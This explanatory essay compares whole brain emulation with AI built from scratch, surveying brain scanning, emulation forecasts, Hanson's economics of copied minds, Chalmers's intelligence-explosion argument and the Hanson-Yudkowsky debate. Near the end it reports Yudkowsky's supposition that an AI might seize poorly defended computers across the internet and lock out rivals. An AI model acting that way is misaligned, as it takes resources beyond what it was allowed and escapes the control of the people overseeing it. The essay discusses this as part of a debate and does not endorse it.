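# Whole brain emulation, AI built from scratch, and which could come first

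## Brain emulation, AI built from scratch and recursive self-improvement

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a human-like mind in a computer. Engineers would build a model that reproduces the parts and causal dynamics of a whole brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The running program is called an emulation, and making one of a particular person is called uploading. Nobody has emulated the whole brain of a human or any other mammal.

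The main alternative to whole brain emulation is AI built from scratch, which people design or train without copying a particular brain. Almost all AI now in use is of this kind. Some of its developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, and then superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all such work. Either approach could produce minds that run on computers and that their owners can copy. But the two require very different knowledge and equipment, and it matters a good deal which arrives first.

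### The steps of an emulation

Brains are networks of neurons, cells that send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. Two neurons meet at a synapse, where a spike in the first makes the second more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over a lifetime, and neurons themselves change too. The changes that underlie learning and memory are called plasticity. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists reported in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), 70.5% agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on the pattern of connections and the strengths of synapses. The evidence is still not conclusive, as Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) acknowledged in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* after seventy years of research on the idea. Any plan to copy a mind by copying its synapses relies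 on the majority view being right.

The first step is to preserve the brain with aldehydes, chemicals such as formaldehyde that bind proteins together and hold the tissue in place. Current methods do this after death. If scanning has to wait, the tissue can go into cold storage. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, tracked antifreeze chemicals through three donated human brains and found that they took about nine months to spread throughout. In a first trial on small pieces of dog brain, the team froze the tissue too soon, and ice crystals formed in the white matter. A slower schedule kept the fine structure intact.

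Preservation also stops all electrical activity and lets the brain's electrochemical gradients run down. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that a brain preserved this way, under ideal conditions, would still hold some readable long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered near 10% and 75%.

A machine then cuts the brain into sections some tens of nanometres thick (a human hair is more than a thousand times thicker), and electron microscopes photograph them in enough detail to show single synapses. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte, or a million terabytes. Those of a human brain would need 2,000 to nearly 3,000 times as much. Electron microscopes also show little of the chemistry that helps determine how strongly a synapse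 acts. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and it keeps labels on particular proteins.

Software then follows each neuron's branches from one section to the next, and people correct the places where it has merged two cells or split one in two. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at $100 per neuron would cost more than $8 trillion.

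A connectome does not run. It needs a functional model, the rules that say how the mapped neurons and synapses respond to input and change over time. One of the simplest in use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, in which the cell's voltage V follows the equation

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I(t)

Here I(t) is the input arriving through the synapses, R converts that input into voltage, V_rest is the resting level, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards it. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The spike then raises or lowers the input of every neuron downstream, in proportion to the strength of each synapse. More detailed models simulate the separate ion channels in the cell's membrane.

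The equation is easy to write, but finding the values to put in it is hard. Neurons differ in their thresholds and synapses in their strengths, and the wiring alone doesn't determine many of these values. Where researchers have recordings from living neurons, they fit the values to them. In humans, such recordings come from clinical patients and cover tiny volumes, so most of the values would have to be inferred from the brain's structure and chemistry. Nobody yet knows how to infer function from structure reliably. The model also needs rules for plasticity. Without them, an emulation might recall its past but be unable to form new lasting memories.

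Finally, programmers connect the model to a robot or a simulated body in simulated surroundings. Light and sound drive the sensory neurons, motor neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the senses receive. This loop may also have to include hormones and other chemical signals from the body. Memory is probably a tighter limit than computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single current graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain made of simple neurons, but the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the processor has 288 gigabytes.

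### Simulation, emulation and upload

A simulation reproduces a system's behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines the distinction formally. Suppose a brain in state x(t) receives input I and changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), while a second function g turns its state into behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own rule F and output function G simulates the brain if it produces the same behaviour, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, under a one-to-one matching of the program's states to the brain's.

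No program could meet a strict standard for brain emulation, because brains are probably chaotic and even two almost identical copies would soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory trace itself, or report that there was none.

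An emulation of a species-typical human brain would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. An upload, by contrast, has to resemble one person more closely than it resembles anyone else and keep most of that person's memories and skills.

News coverage tends to conflate all of this. In March 2026 Andregg, the head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that a fly's connectome with a simple neuron model was steering a virtual body, and outlets such as Futurism repeated the claim. Two days later Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account, in which plasticity and learning were largely missing and walking was handled by controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been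 uploaded* called this a generic model, which seems right. Grooming and feeding are stereotyped across the species, so they don't show which fly supplied the wiring. They may not even show that the wiring came from a fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a system with a worm's connectome to walk a virtual fly's body.

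### Three routes and what each requires

Between emulation and AI built from scratch lies brain-inspired AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a person.

| | Emulation | Brain-inspired AI | AI built from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must understand | How each type of neuron and synapse responds and changes | Which of the brain's mechanisms do useful work, and how to restate them in software | How to set up a system and a learning procedure that lead to general ability |
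| What they must measure | One entire brain at the level of synapses, with enough about its activity or chemistry to set the model's values | Selected circuits, cell types and learning rules, from any number of brains | Performance on tasks; no brain data |
| What equipment they need | Preservation laboratories, large numbers of microscopes, zettabytes of storage, computers with very large memories | Neuroscience laboratories and computers, sometimes specialised chips | Data centres and large collections of training data |

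Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. Researchers would need a complete record of the brain's low-level parts, together with the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They would also need some theory to decide which details to record, and some knowledge of higher-level function to tell whether the emulation works. The approach would fail if small-scale chemistry that the scan misses turns out to shape behaviour.

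AI built from scratch needs no brain data, but developers need some other way to produce intelligence. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) lists writing the program by hand, machine learning and artificial evolution, and doubts that the first will succeed. Today's developers mostly rely on machine learning. They start with a network of adjustable numbers and change them slightly, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. This can produce a capable system whose makers cannot explain how it works inside. Like brain emulation, this route could produce a working mind before anyone has a theory of it.

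The brain-inspired route to AI can make use of partial brain emulations. An emulation of only some brain parts or mechanisms is no use to a person who wants to be uploaded, but engineers might still learn something from it. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results to find uses in pattern recognition and AI. The border between brain-inspired AI and AI built from scratch is blurred, because artificial neural networks are also built from simplified neurons and synapses.

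### Recursive self-improvement and the singularity

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI or an emulation improves the systems that make the next improvements. An example is an AI that finds a better way of training AI, if the AI trained that way then finds an even better one. A program that tidies up an accounting system does not qualify, because the accounting system does not make the next improvement.

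The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that outdid the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the resulting rapid rise in capability an intelligence explosion. He also thought that building the first such machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, so his expectation was fairly close to brain-inspired AI.

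Self-improvement can also level off before it leads to an intelligence explosion, which requires returns that hold up over many generations. Chalmers considers a case of diminishing returns in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never exceed about 21%.

"Improvement" can mean several things that people often confuse. One is faster thinking. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would do a century of thinking in a year without being any cleverer. Faster thinking can still lead to further gains in speed. Chalmers quotes an illustration by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers run on the computers they are improving, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third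 takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would in theory become infinite. Physical limits would stop the process well before speed became infinite, though perhaps at a level far above the human one.

Another kind of gain comes from making more copies. Raising and educating a human researcher takes decades, while adding a digital one takes only as long as copying a file and finding a computer to run it on. A thousand copies can do the work of a thousand people, though they all start with the same gaps in their knowledge.

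Better design means a mind that can solve problems its predecessor could not have solved at any speed. A working emulation could be sped up and copied as soon as the hardware allowed, but Chalmers points out that emulating a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent. AI built from scratch is easier to extend because its makers can alter the program or the learning process that produced it.

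Writers use "singularity" in at least three senses. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He himself uses the word for the intelligence explosion. It is clearer to reserve "technological singularity" for the hypothesised transition after an intelligence explosion, when change outruns existing institutions and forecasts. An explosion that levelled off early might never cause that transition.

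### What people disagree about

The first dispute is over whether brain emulation or AI built from scratch will be achieved sooner. Emulation copies an existing physical brain, which requires many measurements. Building AI from scratch avoids those measurements, but works only if the method is good enough.

People also disagree about how the first of these technologies to arrive would affect the others. An advanced AI might do the neuroscience that uploading still lacks, so that emulations follow within a few years. Or it might leave people with little reason to build emulations, or unable to build them. If emulations came first, fast copies of human researchers could build a superintelligence. Research from an unfinished emulation project might also give AI developers the ideas they need to finish first.

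If an emulation has moral status, meaning that its interests count morally for its own sake, then switching it off or running it as unpaid labour could be a serious wrong. But if it also had the rights of a citizen, it could outvote a city by making a million copies of itself before polling day. Election law is written on the assumption that new voters arrive slowly, through births. Biological humans also have interests that need protecting from digital majorities and from a superintelligence that may not need their work or consent.

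## The view that emulation could come first

### Copying software without understanding it

People who expect emulation to come first usually think that designing a mind will take much longer than building a computer able to run one. Robin Hanson made this argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), after nine years in AI research. He imagined a time when computers were as powerful as the brain but engineers still didn't know how to program them with human-level intelligence. If neuroscientists had good models of small brain units such as synapses and single cells by then, he thought it would be possible to emulate a whole brain with little idea of how it is organised.

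Programmers do something similar when they port old software to a new machine. They don't need to know how the software works if they understand the language it was written in. The brain's counterpart to that language is the behaviour of cells and synapses, and an engineer who understood that behaviour could copy a chess player without learning anything about chess.

The argument requires brain units simple enough to model. Hanson thought ordinary physics and biochemistry ensured that a good enough model existed, but conceded that it might be hard to find. A nearly right model could be useless. For example, he expected an emulation to go mad or attempt suicide if the model was wrong about how hormones regulate emotion.

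The argument also requires that AI be very hard to build from scratch. Hanson based this on his own impression of the field and acknowledged in a footnote that many AI researchers disagreed. He gives a fuller reason in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he describes intelligence as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, AI developers have to build these tools one by one, while a copied brain would already have all of them.

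### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom tried to work out what such a copy would require. Their roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which Hanson attended, and much of it concerns how finely a model has to represent the brain. It lists eleven levels of detail, from level 1, which describes only the mind's high-level information processing, to level 11, which includes quantum interactions between molecules. More detailed levels require much more computing power but tend to require less theory, because scientists understand molecules better than they understand what brain regions compute.

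An informal poll at the workshop produced an apparent consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought that coarser models might do, and two thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. For levels 4 to 6, Sandberg and Bostrom give these requirements for a human brain running in real time:

| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Enough computing for $1 million, ordinary computers | Enough computing, supercomputers |
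|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each cell | 10²² | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2087 | 2044 |

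The dates are the earliest years in which the computing power would be available. They leave out the time needed to build the scanners or work out the neuroscience.

Some of the figures also look wrong. For level 4, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ connections, 10 calculations per connection and 1,000 time steps a second. These multiply to 10¹⁹, but the printed total is 10¹⁸. At the roadmap's growth rates, correcting the total would make the projected date for level 4 about six years later on ordinary computers and four years later on supercomputers. A survey of such estimates by AI Impacts (2015) repeats the lower figure.

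The original table puts the supercomputer dates under a $1 million heading too, which is hard to believe. The same column gives 2008 for a coarser level 3 model because of Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos, but Sandberg and Bostrom elsewhere put the cost of that year's top machine at about $100 million. The column makes more sense as dates for the fastest computer in the world, whatever its price.

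A $1 billion project using ordinary computers would reach each level about 19 years sooner, which puts level 5 at 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, the computing for a human emulation should be available before mid-century, and for simple mammals one or two decades earlier. But nobody knows whether level 5 is detailed enough, and each level down the list needs much more computing than the one before. Level 6 needs ten million times as much as level 4.

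### Why emulation seemed easier to forecast

Emulation has a working example in the living brain, which shows that a physical system of a certain size can think. Anatomists can count the brain's parts, but AI developers have no such list to complete, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom complained that AI had no clear measure of how far it was from success. For emulation, they could compare the resolution of existing microscopes with the 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres they thought a scan would need, or the current price of computing with the price emulation would require.

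They could also name milestones. A team would first show that it could deduce from a scan alone how neurons function, by testing its methods on tissue whose behaviour it already knew. It would then build an automated system that turned a tissue sample into a running model. Emulations of whole animals would follow, perhaps starting with a worm, then a snail or an insect, then a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. For the snail or insect, they proposed training the animal before scanning it and then checking whether the emulation still responds as trained, which a generic model of the species would not do.

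The milestones have an order but no dates. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that computing has long improved steadily because huge markets pay for it, while the work specific to emulation, such as inferring cell properties from images, has few researchers and little funding. They called that work the hardest part to forecast. So the most reliable trend was in computing, which helps AI developers just as much.

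Their optimism about small animals also looks premature. In 2008 they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, yet Eon Systems' virtual fly of 2026 still had little plasticity or learning. Brain mapping has become much cheaper, however, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how a complete mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million.

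### Sandberg's Monte Carlo forecast

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a 2014 working paper by Sandberg, gives a median date of 2064 for human emulation. Some writers mistakenly credit this figure to the 2008 roadmap. A Monte Carlo model runs the same calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, then counts how often each result comes up.

For each run, Sandberg randomly chose a required level of detail, centred near level 5, and took the computing requirement for that level from the roadmap. He also randomly chose a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. He then projected the price of computing by fitting an S-shaped curve to randomly resampled historical data, so that progress eventually levelled off. He counted the hardware as ready in the first year when the budget could buy enough computing power.

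Scanning and neuroscience had dates of their own. Serious work began at some point within 30 years. Scanning then took about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, while the time for neuroscience had a standard deviation of 30. An emulation needs all three, so it arrived with the last of them:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those that produced an emulation, half did so before 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% of the probability lay before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

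The median covers only the runs in which emulation arrived. In the other 20%, computing levelled off too early. If those runs count as "never", the median moves to somewhere between 2064 and 2080. Sandberg also assumed that brains can be emulated in principle, because he saw no way to put a probability on that assumption.

The forecast depends heavily on the computing data and the curve fitted to it. With an older dataset, the median moved earlier, to 2059, but 51% of runs never reached emulation, so a forecast that counted those runs would have no median date. With a plain exponential curve instead of the S-shaped one, the median moved later, to 2115. Although an exponential never levels off, the fitted curve followed the slower long-run trend and missed the acceleration after 2000.

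Sandberg wrote that these alternatives did not change his conclusions drastically. That is fair for his broad claim that the chance of emulation could go from negligible to substantial within a few decades, but hard to accept for the estimated date, which moves by half a century. He acknowledged that the model mostly combines his own guesses, so 2064 deserves no more confidence than those guesses do. The model also leaves out AI development, so it can't show whether emulation or AI would come first.

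The model is more useful for judging how suddenly emulation might arrive. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, people get years of warning from emulated animals, and the first human emulation costs at least $1 million to run in real time. If neuroscience is last, computers may already be so cheap that $1 million pays for many emulations at once, or even billions in some of Sandberg's model runs.

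### The economics of copying

Hanson had worked through the consequences of such a crowd twenty years earlier. His example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and is deciding whether to let someone copy her. Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that the loan for a copy's computer costs $10,000 a year to repay, and that she would think life worth living on $20,000. A copy could repay the loan and still live well, so she agrees, and the copy then makes the same choice. Copying stops when the wage has fallen to $30,000, which just covers the loan payment and the $20,000.

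Most lawyers may find the idea repugnant, but a handful of willing ones is enough, provided that nobody stops them and they don't conspire to keep wages up. The number of lawyers then rises, many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of the profession are copies of one person.

Since copies arrive already trained, their population could grow as fast as factories could make computers and lenders would finance them. Hanson expected this to select for unusual values. People who could bear hard lives on low pay would make more copies, and investors would seek them as good credit risks. Over many rounds of copying, he thought, selection would favour whatever brought a family of copies the best long-term financial return. Copies would still have leisure where it made them more productive.

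Wages per head would fall, for biological humans as well as emulations. Total wealth would rise, because there would be far more workers and land, buildings and company shares would be worth more. From this Hanson concluded that almost everyone could be better off. People who owned a broad mix of assets would gain more from them than they lost in wages, but people who had only their wages would lose. Hanson advised people to diversify their savings, and he preferred taxing copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to those who lost out. He admitted that political systems had often failed to reach bargains of this kind.

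He also argued against delaying uploading. If governments held it back, computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the first emulations would be faster and cheaper to copy, and would have a larger head start over later ones.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) keeps the mechanism and makes it much more specific. ("Em" is short for "emulation.") The 1994 essay gave no date, but Hanson now expected cheap emulations within perhaps a century, and an economy that doubled in size every few weeks. Once emulations of about 1,000 people were competing for jobs, and developers had found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Total wages would still be a larger share of world income than they are now, because there would be so many workers.

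The book also adds short-lived copies, which do most of the work. They start in the morning and end or retire by the close of the working day. Hanson thinks they would regard ending as forgetting a day's work rather than as death. He also stresses that emulations could be poor without suffering hunger, sickness or pain. Biological humans live comfortably at the margins of this society, but Hanson told Klein, an editor at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, that they would all have to retire. They would live on their investments, which again leaves open what would happen to people who have none.

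### The premise that machine learning weakened

All of this requires a long period in which emulations exist and AI can't yet do their jobs. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that when emulations arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human level. He based this on conversations with AI researchers, who typically told him that their own specialities had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. He calculated that at this pace the whole distance would take two to four centuries. The method relies on researchers' impressions and assumes that the pace doesn't increase.

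Machine learning has weakened this premise more than any other. Porting a brain seemed to have an advantage because it could produce a mind that nobody understood, while programmers seemed to need a theory of the mind they were writing. But developers can also train a neural network without such a theory. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin writes that a sensible futurist would have bet against both technologies a quarter of a century ago. Since then, he writes, machine learning has led to digital intelligence and brain measurement has not.

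The porting argument still holds, since people may be able to copy a brain without understanding it. Much of the economics holds too. A trained program that could do a lawyer's job would be at least as easy to copy as an emulated lawyer, and Hanson noted in 1994 that his advice on savings applied equally if AI came first. But the income would go to different recipients, because such a program wouldn't need a wage that made its life worth living.

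Hanson has also taken other possibilities seriously. In a research proposal to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he listed emulation as one of three ways AI might first reach human level, along with a steady accumulation of software tools and a dramatic breakthrough in design. He offered to spend three years studying the accumulation of tools. The critical essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later, less specific forecast, in which he expects AI to transform the economy "perhaps in the form of brain emulations" but perhaps in "more alien forms".

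Sandberg still follows the technical work closely, and he called the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he had seen. He was praising its measurements, not predicting which technology will come first. In 2023 he co-chaired the Oxford meeting recorded in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). According to Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, shorter forecasts for AGI had led some people to ask whether they could speed up emulation, in the hope that minds copied from humans would make unsafe AI less of a danger. People who want to speed up emulation for this reason already accept that AI may otherwise come first.

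## The view that self-improving AI comes first and uploading follows

Many people who expect AI to come first also expect it to do much of the work that uploading still needs. Their argument has five steps:

1. To upload a person, engineers must scan a whole brain in very fine detail and know how its parts behave.
2. To build AGI, they need only one workable design, and it doesn't have to resemble a brain.
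3. They will find such a design before they can scan and model a whole brain.
4. AI at that level will improve itself and speed up other research, including the research that uploading needs.
5. So uploading will arrive after self-improving AI, and probably as one of its products.

The claim that people will find a design first doesn't follow from the two claims above it. A search with many acceptable answers can still take longer than a search with only one if nobody knows where to look. Hanson thought in 1994 that this was true of AI. Anyone who makes the argument has to explain why inventing a mind would be quicker than copying one.

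### Yudkowsky's early version

Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was making this argument by 1999. In November 1996, he had announced his essay *Staring Into the Singularity* in a mailing-list post, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which urged readers to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The essay is the source of the calculation in which computing speed doubles at ever shorter intervals. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021 but later no longer endorsed either the date or the reasoning from hardware trends.

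The comparison with uploading appears in *>H*, a mailing-list post from March 1999 (Yudkowsky, 1999). Another list member had asked why anyone worried about human uploads. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't, because he thought only a smarter-than-human mind could upload a person. He expected that moving a mind from cells to a computer would cause many problems, and that simulating neurons precisely enough to avoid them might take a thousand times more computing power than the mind itself required. He added in passing that uploading "requires incredibly sophisticated nanotechnology", meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule.

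His main reason was that anyone with the hardware and software for uploading would already have more than enough to write a "seed AI", a program that starts below human ability and redesigns itself until it surpasses it. This is a better argument than simply comparing how difficult the two are, because it explains why progress towards uploading would tend to make AI arrive sooner too.

Three months later, in *Re* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called uploading "an order of magnitude more difficult than writing a mind from scratch". He expected AI and nanotechnology to arrive about a decade before uploading. The post is playful (he wrote that by then he would be running an AI on his pocket calculator), and he gave no calculation for the factor of ten.

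He gave fuller dates in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he kept revising after that year. At the then-current rate of progress, he expected nanotechnology around 2010, AI in 2020, uploading in 2040 and widespread uploading in 2060. Each date assumed that none of the other technologies had arrived, so his date for uploading assumed no advanced nanotechnology. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in March that uploading required it. He may have changed his mind or meant the remark loosely, but he put AI first either way.

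The plan was to build a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He thought AI could meet these targets because it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate, while uploading had almost no chance of arriving in time. If nanotechnology did come first, he wanted to have a crude seed AI already designed, so that it could run on the new computers and make up for its poor design by searching through far more possibilities, which an unfinished brain scan could not do.

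Neither the nanotechnology nor AGI arrived by the dates he gave, and he later called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete. But the order he proposed doesn't depend on those dates.

### What each project needs

The claim that uploading is very demanding has held up well, but the claim that it needs nanotechnology has not. Laboratories already scan small brains using the method in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that ordinary incremental progress could deliver the necessary scanning, image processing and computers by very roughly mid-century. Microscopes could already resolve much finer detail than necessary, but they were too slow.

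The guide also mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that emulation is infeasible because a model of the brain would have to represent individual molecules. If he is right, AI will come before uploading, but uploading may never follow.

Evolution supports the claim that AI needs only some workable design. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution may have been very lucky. Any beings able to ask how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere, so we may learn little about the odds from our own existence.

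Another difficulty is cost. A commenter on the reading group's guide cites Bostrom's estimate that rerunning evolution on computers would take 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is one calculation a second for a year. The commenter reckoned that $500 billion would buy about 10²⁰ FLOPS-years, at least ten billion times too little. Another commenter pointed out that the estimate covers only the simulated neurons and leaves out the computation needed to test which creatures are intelligent.

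But developers don't have to repeat what evolution did. The first commenter noted that the usual method of training a neural network works out how to adjust all its parameters together, which could save a factor of up to ten billion. In evolution, a mutation is tested only by whether the animal does better. Developers can also keep whatever scores well on a test of intelligence, even if it couldn't survive in the wild.

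Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could pick more than one. According to the guide, none of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI picked whole brain emulation, while 46% of those from AGI conferences did. The question did not cover which technology would come first, and someone could expect brain research to help AI without expecting a finished emulation. The survey also predates most of the recent progress in machine learning.

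Chalmers was also cautious about AI. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He pointed out that pioneers of one method after another had made predictions that seemed reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

Since then the case for AI coming first has become much stronger, but not in the way Yudkowsky expected. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that a seed AI would take a huge amount of brilliant programming, and he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Today's most capable systems come from fairly simple training methods applied on an enormous scale, which is much closer to the approach he rejected. Companies can scale up that approach by spending more money.

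### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

Building AGI first would not by itself bring uploading any closer. For that, AI also has to speed up research, and in the strongest version of the argument it does so by becoming superintelligent. Chalmers set out the reasoning formally. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he puts at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His premises are:

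1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. All three premises have an exception for what Chalmers calls defeaters, which are things, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban, that stop people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

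One of his arguments for the first premise is that if the brain is a machine and people will one day be able to emulate it, then they will one day be able to make a human-level AI. He counts an emulation as AI here, so the premise is compatible with either route coming first. He also measures intelligence purely by behaviour and sets aside whether such a machine would really think or feel, because a machine that only behaved like a superintelligence would still transform the world.

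Chalmers argues that getting from AI to AI+ requires making the first AI by an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Emulation also fails this condition, since copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning probably meets it.

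Chalmers doesn't think this condition rules out an intelligence explosion that starts with emulation. Fast emulated researchers, or a better understanding of the brain, could help people find an extendible method. But if AI built from scratch comes first, developers will probably have such a method already.

For the last step he needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation is δ times as capable as the one that designed it. After n generations, capability has grown by a factor of δⁿ, so a hundredfold increase takes

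n = log(100) / log(δ)

generations. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, that comes to 49 generations. If each is 50% more capable, it comes to 12.

The formula doesn't include the length of a generation, so 49 generations could take 49 weeks or 49 years. Chalmers expects later generations to be quick because the AI designers will be running on hardware much faster than a brain. However, they will also have to wait for training runs, experiments and new chips, and faster thinking only partly shortens those waits.

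The proportionality thesis could also be false. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and replies that small differences in ability can have very large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This isn't a very good example, because Turing built on other people's mathematics and teams of engineers turned the idea into machines. Comparing him with an average person also doesn't show how much a slightly better AI designer would improve its successor.

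Another obstacle, which matters more for uploading, is that an AI might become steadily better at designing AI without becoming equally good at other things. Chalmers replies that it might only need to design another system that is good at them. Such a system would help if uploading were held up by a lack of talented neuroscientists, but less if it were held up by a lack of human brain tissue, microscopes and recordings from living neurons, which programming cannot supply directly.

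Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the AI systems, won't want to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. If governments halted advanced AI for decades while brain research continued, uploading could come first even though it is harder.

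### The dispute with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 about whether one small team, or even one AI, could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" is the debaters' word for an AI rapidly increasing its own abilities.

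Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to continue until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, he wrote, but the gains usually run out quickly. He thought at most three bursts of tool improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

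He then gave the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood how powerful computers could be earlier than almost anyone, and his team spent years on the kind of loop that UberTool was supposed to exploit. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect a small group of AIs to be an exception.

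Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or changes the competitor's own structure. He called this "recursivity" and thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world when Engelbart's team had not. He also thought an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then keep other AIs out of them. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs would gain more from an early lead than human teams with good tools would.

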